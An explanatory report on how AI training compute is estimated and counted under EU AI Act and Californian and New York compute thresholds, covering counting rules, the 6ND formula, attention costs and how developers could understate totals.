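# Estimating AI training compute for regulatory thresholds, and how far it can be understated

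## Which laws set compute thresholds and what a developer must estimate

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used it to identify models that need oversight. When a model's training compute exceeds a fixed figure, called a compute threshold, its developer takes on legal duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Developers estimate training compute themselves, either from the size of the model and its training data or from records of the chips they ran. The result depends partly on which operations a given law includes.

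### Operations, parameters and stages of training

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed. Writers often use "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, which can cause confusion. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds), and reaching 10^25 FLOP, the EU's main threshold, in a week would take about 53,000 of them. A real training run would need more chips, because they are idle part of the time.

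Training uses those operations to adjust the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has many billions of them. Text reaches the model as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. In a forward pass, the model turns tokens into a prediction, typically of the next token. In the backward pass that follows, the computer calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Pre-training repeats this over a vast body of general data. Post-training is what developers do to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning it on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from the score each one receives.

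### Why legislators chose compute

A regulator that wants to act before a model is released can use training compute as a threshold because developers book and budget for chips well ahead. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a recital of the EU AI Act (part of the law's explanatory preamble), which says that training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources". A model's abilities can't be tested until it exists, and nobody knows how many users it will have until after release. More compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small firms. Compute also roughly tracks ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's prediction error. As the error falls, models tend to become more capable, which also makes their misuse or failure more serious.

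Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without learning the details of the model. They also argue that evasion is largely self-defeating, because a developer who trains with less compute to stay under a threshold generally ends up with a weaker and less risky model. That argument doesn't apply to a developer who uses the same amount of compute but reports less, or who arranges the work so that some of the operations fall outside the legal definition.

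The same paper concedes that no standard method of measuring compute exists, but argues that the exact details are not critical while the compute of the largest pre-training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a twofold error equals six months of growth. An error of that size is tolerable for distinguishing one generation of models from the next, but it determines whether the duties apply to a developer whose model lies somewhere between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

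Compute is a crude measure of danger. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May. Some models trained with little compute could do serious harm, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. The researcher Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that thresholds may quickly become obsolete for such reasons. Heim and Koessler reply that the compute requirement falls gradually, and that compute should serve only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself informing the choice of safeguards.

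### The thresholds and their legal status

| Rule | Figure | What follows above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | The model ordinarily counts as general-purpose | In use, not legally binding |
| EU guidelines, for modifiers | One third of the original model's training compute | The modifier becomes a provider | In use, not legally binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
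| California, SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The model is a "frontier model" | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The model is a "frontier model" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion rule | 10^26 operations | Export licence for the weights of closed models | Rescinded in May 2025 |

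### The European Union

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and puts heavier duties on the providers of those with "systemic risk". (A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) The Act itself sets the compute figure for systemic risk, 10^25. The figure for general-purpose models, 10^23, has lower legal rank because it comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

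Under the guidelines, a model above 10^23 FLOP ordinarily counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission first proposed 10^22 and raised the figure after a public consultation. On its question-and-answer page, it describes 10^23 as typical of models with one billion parameters and a large dataset. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the category if it does only a narrow range of tasks, and a versatile model can qualify with less compute. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider may therefore need a compute estimate even for a model far below 10^25, unless it can use the exemption for free and open-source models.

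Above 10^25, that exemption no longer applies. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, bases the presumption on the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, which includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, which tries to make it fail), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider may argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider so. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

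The European Commission explains that it can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it finds that the model matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact. The threshold still matters because a provider above it must argue that its model does not belong in the category, whereas the Commission must first notice a model below it and then show that it does.

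A company that fine-tunes somebody else's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than one third of the compute that went into the original. If the original took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Because many developers keep their compute figures secret, the guidelines also set fallback thresholds for a modifier who cannot know or estimate the original total. The fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

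The fallback is usually much stricter. In the example above, a modifier who did not know the original total would cross the threshold with a sixtieth of the compute. Modifiers therefore have good reason to find out that total, or at least to estimate it defensibly.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the duties that go with them. According to Slaughter and May, the Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold for now and more to do so later.

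### The United States

State laws set the American thresholds that are in force or about to take effect. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations closes a gap in the European wording, since chips can also multiply whole numbers. The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it through later work.

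The definition of a frontier developer also covers anyone who has begun to train a model and "intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26, so a developer has to forecast the total before training ends. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new frontier model. Most of the other duties, including publishing a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments, fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenues above $500 million. Only these large developers face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. A Californian developer has to know whether its model passed 10^26, but the statute does not require it to publish the figure or the calculation, in the deployment report or elsewhere.

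The legislature seems to have foreseen that this could cause problems. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

New York adopted California's definition almost word for word. The version that legislators first passed applied only to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the cost test, so the operation count alone determines whether a foundation model is a frontier model. It keeps California's $500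 million revenue tier but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both states took the 10^26 figure from federal policy that no longer exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more compute than that, share the results of adversarial tests and report how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion rule, an export regulation that the Commerce Department issued that same month, required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the same threshold. The department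 announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

A federal threshold is again under discussion. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November 2026, arguing that it would burden smaller developers and favour rich laboratories.

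### Enforcement and the age of the European figure

The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, including for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

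Enforcement has begun with a threshold that many people consider out of date. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary, which it can do by delegated act, without a new law. In 2025 France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own firms, the regulatory news service MLex reported, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change and that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. No amendment appears to have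 followed.

The guidelines also seem unchanged, although Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The Commission's page gives 18 July 2025 and lists no amended version, and the figure Mayer Brown describes as current is still 10^23. Mayer Brown most likely got the year wrong.

An inaccurate total matters more the closer a model is to a threshold. Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. A developer at that scale would have to leave out 99% of its operations to report no more than 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and 90% to report no more than 10^26, the Californian one. A developer whose model took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to leave out only a third to avoid the European presumption.

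## Deciding which computation counts

Before choosing a formula, an estimator must decide which operations to count. A developer's chips adjust the weights of the model it will release, but they also generate training data, run other models that grade its answers, and test versions that nobody outside the company will use. When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, the choice made little difference because pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute. That figure comes from *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which the research group Epoch AI wrote in 2025 with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers have since moved more compute into other stages, so two careful estimators can now reach different totals for the same model by counting different operations.

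### Four published tests

Recital 111 of the AI Act describes cumulative training compute as the computation behind activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a broader working rule, under which providers should account for all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", particularly any that directly contributes to parameter updates. Because this rule depends on the compute's effect rather than the developer's intent, a provider can't exclude a training run by claiming it had another purpose.

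The Commission declined to write a complete list of what to include, because methods change too fast. It did give examples of what a provider may leave out:

- generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces), if the data is publicly accessible
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or faulty behaviour
- research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
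- training the "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputation, which repeats part of the forward pass to save memory

The European Commission's first proposal, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), would have excluded all compute used before the large pre-training run, including small test runs and the tuning of settings. The final text still excludes a small early run if researchers use only what they learned from it, but counts its compute if its weights become the starting point of the large run.

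A developer in Europe may need to calculate two totals. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The cumulative definition applies to models with systemic risk, and to determining whether a model has systemic risk. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP and uses another 3 × 10^22 to generate private training data, the model stays below 10^23, the figure for general-purpose models, on the narrow definition, but its cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23. The European Commission's question-and-answer page describes the 10^23 figure as "cumulative compute". However, the guidelines are more carefully written and are the basis for enforcement, so the narrow definition is probably the right one for that figure.

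The count continues after release. The Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, and its question-and-answer page says that a "release" with a new name may not legally be a new model. A provider that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and later uses another 2 × 10^24 to upgrade it has therefore passed 10^25. This is hard to reconcile with the recital's words "prior to deployment", but the guidelines tell providers to monitor their compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

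The second test comes from *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service. Under this test, a doubtful activity counts if its computation either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Outside experts wrote the study, and their test does not bind the Commission, which took advice from the same pool of experts when it wrote the guidelines.

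Erben and colleagues illustrate the question about inputs with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, while training on that move took only about 10^11. They count the search because the moves suited the program's strength at that moment and would have been much less useful to another model. An estimator who counted only the weight updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. They exclude a dataset that any developer could reuse, no matter how much compute went into making it. They acknowledge that this exclusion departs from recital 111, which includes synthetic data generation in training compute.

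The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its own test in 2024 in *Measuring Training Compute*. It treats a system as one model only if the parts have been trained together, at least partly "end-to-end". If a developer joins several independently trained models and then trains the result further, they become one model and all of their compute counts. A chat model and a separate safety filter that have never been trained together remain two models with two totals. The Forum also excludes training runs whose weights do not enter the released model. Where several variants of one foundation model each pass a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The Forum represents companies that the thresholds are likely to cover, which is a reason for some caution, although Erben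 and colleagues reached many of the same conclusions.

In 2025, Casper, Bailey and Schreier proposed the widest boundary. Their principles count all the compute a developer uses in developing a model, whether or not it affects the final weights, except compute used only for safety work. They aimed to leave developers few loopholes without discouraging them from reducing risk.

### The tests side by side

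"Silent" means that a text does not settle the matter. The entries for Casper, Bailey and Schreier apply their general rule to each activity.

| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper, Bailey and Schreier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning the released model | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Earlier training of one model used as a starting point | Counts | Counts | Silent | Counts if the developer paid for it |
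| Several finished models built into one mixture-of-experts model | Sum of all | Largest one only | Sum of all, if they then train together | Counts if the developer paid for it |
| Merging or averaging weights | Counts | Counts, with shared training counted once | Silent unless further training follows | Counts if the developer paid for it |
| Ensemble of models that stay separate | Silent | Separate totals | Separate totals | General rule does not settle it |
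| Image or audio part trained separately, then joined | Counts | Counts | Counts if the parts then train together | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Excluded if reusable | Silent | Counts |
| Training teachers and reward models | Excluded | Mostly excluded | Silent | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Excluded if purely diagnostic | Excluded unless the results feed training | Silent | Exempt if only for safety |
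| Training that serves only safety | Counts | Counts | Silent | Exempt |

The choice of counting rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a language model, 1.5 × 10^24 to train an image component separately, and 0.8 × 10^24 to fine-tune the two together. It also uses 1.2 × 10^24 to generate reusable training data that it keeps private, and 2.5 × 10^24 on experiments that fail. Erben and colleagues would count 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold. The Forum's test doesn't mention synthetic data, and gives the same figure if that means the data is excluded. The Commission's rule includes the synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would also count the failed experiments, for a total of 1.3 × 10^25, 40% more than the lowest figure.

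### Starting from existing weights

Training can begin from the weights of an existing model instead of from random numbers, a practice called weight initialisation. The European Commission counts the compute that went into those weights. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP to turn it into a successor, the successor's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The result can change if a different company does the second round of training, because the one-third threshold for modifiers then applies. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company does not become a provider because it added less than one-third of the original compute (3 × 10^24), and the original developer stayed below 10^25.

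The European Commission's April 2025 draft required a modifier who knew the original model's training compute, or could reasonably be expected to know it, to add the compute used for the modification and compare the sum with 10^25 FLOP. The final guidelines contain no such rule. That seems to leave a gap for modified models between 1 and about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, whose makers may have none of the systemic-risk duties. However, the one-third threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

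It isn't always obvious who modified a model, such as when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online interface. The Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in such cases. If the original provider made the modification, the compute used is added to the original model's running total, with no one-third allowance.

### Do ten models of 10^25 make 10^26?

The hardest case that Erben and colleagues raise is a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. By their own test, the total should be 10^26 FLOP, since all of that compute shaped weights in the final model. They nevertheless recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They reason that such a combination mostly draws on abilities its parts already have and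 need not create new ones. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had seen no evidence that this would become common, but they suggest that regulators reconsider whether to add up the compute of all the models if it does.

When a developer combines smaller models into one, the Commission adds up their training compute. Its April draft gave the mixture-of-experts technique as an example of such a combination. The final text drops that example, perhaps because developers usually train mixture-of-experts models as a whole rather than assembling them from finished models. A model assembled from finished ones would still fall under the final wording, which covers the integration of "pre-existing model weights".

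The two approaches can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold. If each of the ten models took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer then trained the combination with another 5 × 10^23, the Commission's rule gives 9.05 × 10^25, about nine times the European threshold. Counting only the largest model and the joint training gives 9.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, so the developer would not have to notify anyone. Erben and colleagues may well be right that the combined model is much weaker than one trained from the start with the same compute. But under European law, a provider above the threshold can already try to show that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, so summing leaves the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence.

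### Merging, averaging and ensembles

Merging combines the weights of several models into one new set, often by averaging them. In the simplest version, a developer averages checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in a single run. Each checkpoint's compute includes all earlier training in the run. If a developer averages checkpoints saved at 6, 7 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the correct total is therefore 8 × 10^24. Adding the three figures would give 21 × 10^24 and count the first 6 × 10^24 three times.

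A developer can also merge models it trained on different data into what is sometimes called a model soup. Erben and colleagues count any shared base once, then add the compute unique to each model. With a base of 4 × 10^24 FLOP and ten specialised versions that took 3 × 10^23 each, the total is 7 × 10^24. Adding up ten complete totals of 4.3 × 10^24 would give 4.3 × 10^25 and wrongly put the merged model above the European threshold. The Commission's wording, which refers to the compute "used to train the combined model weights", is less explicit but should lead to the same answer, because the base run took place only once.

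This advice is hard to reconcile with what the same authors say about the ten models. They accept that merging brings diminishing returns, and that counting every model's compute overstates the gain and may discourage a useful technique. But they still add up the unique compute of merged models, while counting only the highest compute of any one model when a developer builds finished models into a mixture of experts. Both techniques put the training of several models into one set of weights. A developer able to use either could lower its total by choosing a mixture of experts.

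In an ensemble, the models stay separate, and software either sends each request to the model best suited to it or collects several answers and picks one. Because no weights change, Erben and colleagues count each model's compute separately. The Frontier Model Forum does the same, provided the models have never trained together. The guidelines do not mention ensembles, and their rule on combining weights does not clearly cover them. Erben and colleagues add that an ensemble usually makes better use of its models' existing abilities without producing new ones. Under the Commission's rule, ten models of 10^25 FLOP count as one model of 10^26 FLOP if the developer fuses their weights, but probably remain ten models of 10^25 FLOP if it puts a router in front of them, even though a customer might not notice the difference.

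### Image and audio parts

Many current models handle pictures or sound as well as text, and developers build them in three main ways. Some train one model on all kinds of data together, so there is only one run to count. Others train a separate model for each kind of data and join them before release. A third group keeps parts of an existing model frozen and trains only the new parts. In all three cases, Erben and colleagues add up all the training behind the released model's parameters, adjusting for the fewer operations that frozen parameters need. The Commission has no specific rule for images or audio, but its provision on existing weights supports the same approach.

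Under the Frontier Model Forum's test, the compute used for separate models is added together only if the developer trains them jointly after connecting them. Suppose a language model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an image model took 3 × 10^24. If the developer connects them and trains the combined model even briefly, the total is at least 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Without joint training, they count as two models, and neither reaches 10^25. The phrase "at least partially" sets no minimum amount of joint training, so a short final stage that uses little compute can add 3 × 10^24 FLOP to the reported figure. A developer just below a threshold would therefore have a reason to skip that stage.

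### Evaluations and red-teaming

Running a finished model on test questions uses compute but does not change the model. The Commission excludes this compute if the testing is "purely diagnostic". Erben and colleagues also exclude it, because they leave out any computation whose outputs never enter a weight update.

The exclusion no longer applies once test results are used in training. For example, red-teamers may collect thousands of prompts that made a model misbehave, and the developer may then fine-tune the model on corrected versions of its answers. The computation that produced those answers generated training data and depended on the state of the model at the time, so it appears to count under both the Commission's criteria and those of Erben and colleagues. Computation used to measure a model's weaknesses during training also appears to count if the developer uses the results to choose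 the next batch of data. Erben and colleagues give this practice, known as active learning, as an example of what to include. An estimator therefore needs to know how the results were used as well as why the test was run.

### Should safety training be exempt?

Casper, Bailey and Schreier want to avoid penalising developers for safety work. If every operation counts toward a threshold, a developer just below it can avoid new duties by skipping a round of safety training, which gives it an incentive to take more of the risk the rule is intended to reduce.

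Erben and colleagues object that nobody can reliably separate training for safety from training for capability. Methods designed for safety can also make a model more capable. For instance, fine-tuning on human preferences can use the same data and weight updates to teach a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. An exemption would require the developer to divide that compute between the two purposes.

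An exemption for safety training would have excluded little compute so far. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B on example answers took roughly 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used in pre-training. Safety examples can account for only part of that 1%, so counting them would give only a developer extremely close to a threshold a reason to skip them. As post-training grows, the exemption would become more valuable both to developers who do honest safety work and to those who relabel ordinary training as safety work.

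The objection is the stronger argument, and it matches the European Commission's position that any compute that directly updates the parameters counts, whatever its purpose. The Commission also holds that safety measures generally do not remove a model from the systemic-risk category. Much safety work is outside the total anyway, including diagnostic testing and, under the Forum's test, the training of a separate safety filter. The remaining dispute is over training that changes the model's own weights, where the two purposes are hardest to tell apart.

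### What American law leaves open

The California and New York statutes count compute used for later modifications as well as the original training run, but their definitions do not mention merged models, ensembles, synthetic data or evaluations. The reference to modifying a "preceding foundation model" suggests that earlier training counts when a developer builds on existing weights, but neither statute gives a method for adding up the compute of several models.

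According to Epoch AI, the usual approach, which President Biden's revoked order also followed, is to count only pre-training and post-training. The order excluded the computation used to generate synthetic data, whereas the EU includes it. Epoch AI's public estimates also count only pre-training and post-training, so they can be lower than a provider's cumulative total under EU rules even when both figures are correct. A California developer near 10^26 has to decide for itself which computation to count, and it does not have to tell the public what it decided.

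## Estimating from parameters and training tokens

Once a developer has settled which stages of training count, it can estimate the compute of each stage from the number of parameters in the model (N) and the number of tokens it processes in that stage (D). The number of operations is approximately 6ND. The European Commission calls this the architecture-based approach. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) to compare models of different sizes, and researchers still use it, for example in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025).

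### Where the six comes from

A language model is a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is multiplying a list of numbers that represents the token by a grid of parameters. The chip multiplies each parameter by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six parameters, so it needs about 12 operations per token. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

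The backward pass takes about 4N operations per token, because the chip does two calculations at every layer, each about as large as the forward one. One produces the gradients for the weights, which measure how much each parameter affects the error. The other produces the gradients for the activations the layer received from the previous layer, which are needed to calculate the previous layer's own gradients. Together, the forward and backward passes take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

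The formula leaves out the operations that update the parameters, which happen only once per batch of tokens. Adam, a common update method, needs about 18 operations per parameter for each update, according to Epoch AI. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in batches of about 16 million tokens, so the updates added less than a five-millionth to the total.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla, who wrote that analysis, also examined when the backward pass doesn't take twice as much compute as the forward pass. The ratio can fall to one in a network whose first layer accounts for most of the computation, because training doesn't compute gradients for anything before that layer. It can rise to three when batches are tiny. Their measurements on small networks agreed, although they had to correct the profiler (software that counts operations while a model runs) for double-counting some operations and missing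 others. Large language models have many layers and huge batches, so a ratio of two is a good estimate for them.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) supplies both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token. (For a mixture-of-experts model, N covers only the active parameters.)

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
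|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, one token | 2 × 405 × 10^9 | 8.1 × 10^11 |
| Backward pass, one token | 4 × 405 × 10^9 | 1.62 × 10^12 |
| Both passes, one token | 6 × 405 × 10^9 | 2.43 × 10^12 |
| Both passes, all tokens | 2.43 × 10^12 × 15.6 × 10^12 | 3.79 × 10^25 |

Meta reports the same figure, rounded to 3.8 × 10^25. That is nearly four times the European threshold for systemic risk.

Estimators differ slightly on which parameters N includes. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table where the model looks up the numbers representing each token, because this gave cleaner scaling laws. The lookup takes almost no arithmetic, but they also left out the final layer, which turns the model's output back into a token and takes far more arithmetic. The choice hardly matters for large models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that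 Kaplan's definition removes 93.5% of the parameters of a 5-million-parameter model, but only 8% of those of a 900-million-parameter model.

The Commission counts all parameters, which could affect a small model near 10^23 FLOP. One of its example models has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If a quarter of those parameters were embeddings and the developer left them out, the estimate would fall to 9.7 × 10^22.

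### What long inputs add

6ND covers only the operations that involve a parameter. Attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the tokens before it, also multiplies the tokens' representations by one another. That work grows with the context length, the number of tokens the model handles at once. Kaplan and colleagues put the extra cost of a forward pass, per token, at:

2 × layers × context length × width

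Width here means how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Attention also takes twice as much compute in the backward pass as in the forward pass, so it adds the same percentage to both.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At a context length of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 3.4 × 10^10 operations to the 8.1 × 10^11 in the forward pass, or 4%. At 131,072 tokens, which developers call 128K, it adds 5.4 × 10^11, or 67%. The percentages are higher for the smaller models in the same family:

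| Model | Layers | Width | Added to 6ND at 8,192 tokens | Added to 6ND at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 13% | 215% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 8% | 123% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 4% | 67% |

Erben and colleagues compared 6ND with a more detailed calculation for the 405B model. They assumed that about 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens and the rest used texts of about 8,000. The detailed total was 4.06 × 10^25, which they describe as about 6% different from 6ND. Nearly all of the difference comes from attention. Adding 4% for the shorter texts and 67% for the longer ones raises the 6ND estimate of 3.79 × 10^25 by about 7%, to 4.07 × 10^25. Even that may be a little high, because Meta lengthened the context in six steps and processed only some of the tokens in that 5% at full length.

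Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives a larger correction. Its attention term is twice the size of Kaplan's because it counts attention from every token to the whole context. With this term, the estimate for the same Llama run is about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A model that predicts the next token attends only to earlier tokens, on average half the context, which matches Kaplan's smaller term. The right term depends on whether the training software skips the unused half of the attention computation, so a developer should record that along with the estimate.

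The Commission offers 6ND for some dense models that are "large", which a footnote explains as having a number of parameters well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. One twelfth is 667 parameters for a context of 8,000 tokens and about 10,900 for a context of 131,072. The smallest model among the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters, so in practice the test doesn't exclude any models.

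The footnote looks like a slip. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the guidelines cite for the formula, compared the model's width with one twelfth of the context length. A standard model has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, so attention increases the number of operations by a fraction equal to the context length divided by 12 times the width. At 8,192 tokens, the width of Llama 3.1 405B is comfortably large, at 24 times one twelfth of the context length. At 131,072 tokens the ratio is only 1.5, and 6ND misses two-fifths of the operations.

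A developer who took the footnote literally could apply 6ND at any context length and wrongly conclude that its model is below a threshold. Suppose it trains a model with the same shape as Llama 3.1 70B on 21.4 trillion tokens, a tenth of them at a context length of 131,072 and the rest at 8,192. 6ND gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Including attention brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it.

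Erben and colleagues recommend plain 6ND in most cases, and a finer formula if training comes to rely mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens or if records of chip use give a very different total. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold, but the example above shows that long sequences can matter for a model close to one even if they make up only a tenth of the tokens. Some developers already train on much longer sequences. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, lists MiniMax-01, a Chinese model whose developer raised the sequence length from 32,000 tokens to a million during training. However, many long-context models use forms of attention that need less compute, and Kaplan's term is too high for them.

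### Repeated data

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. Developers often train on the same data several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Processing a token four times takes four times as much compute as processing it once.

The Commission's examples include a language model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. It processed about 10 trillion tokens in total, so 6ND gives roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold for general-purpose models. Using only the 61 billion unique tokens would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 164 times too low and far below the threshold. Few large models repeat their data so often, but even with two epochs, counting only unique tokens halves the estimate.

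It is safer to calculate the number of training tokens from the training log than from the size of the dataset, because multiplying the tokens in each batch by the number of training steps counts data each time it is used. Epoch AI does this for the original Transformer, the 2017 model from which current language models descend. It multiplies 25,000 tokens per batch by 300,000 steps to get 7.5 billion tokens.

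### Frozen and reused parameters

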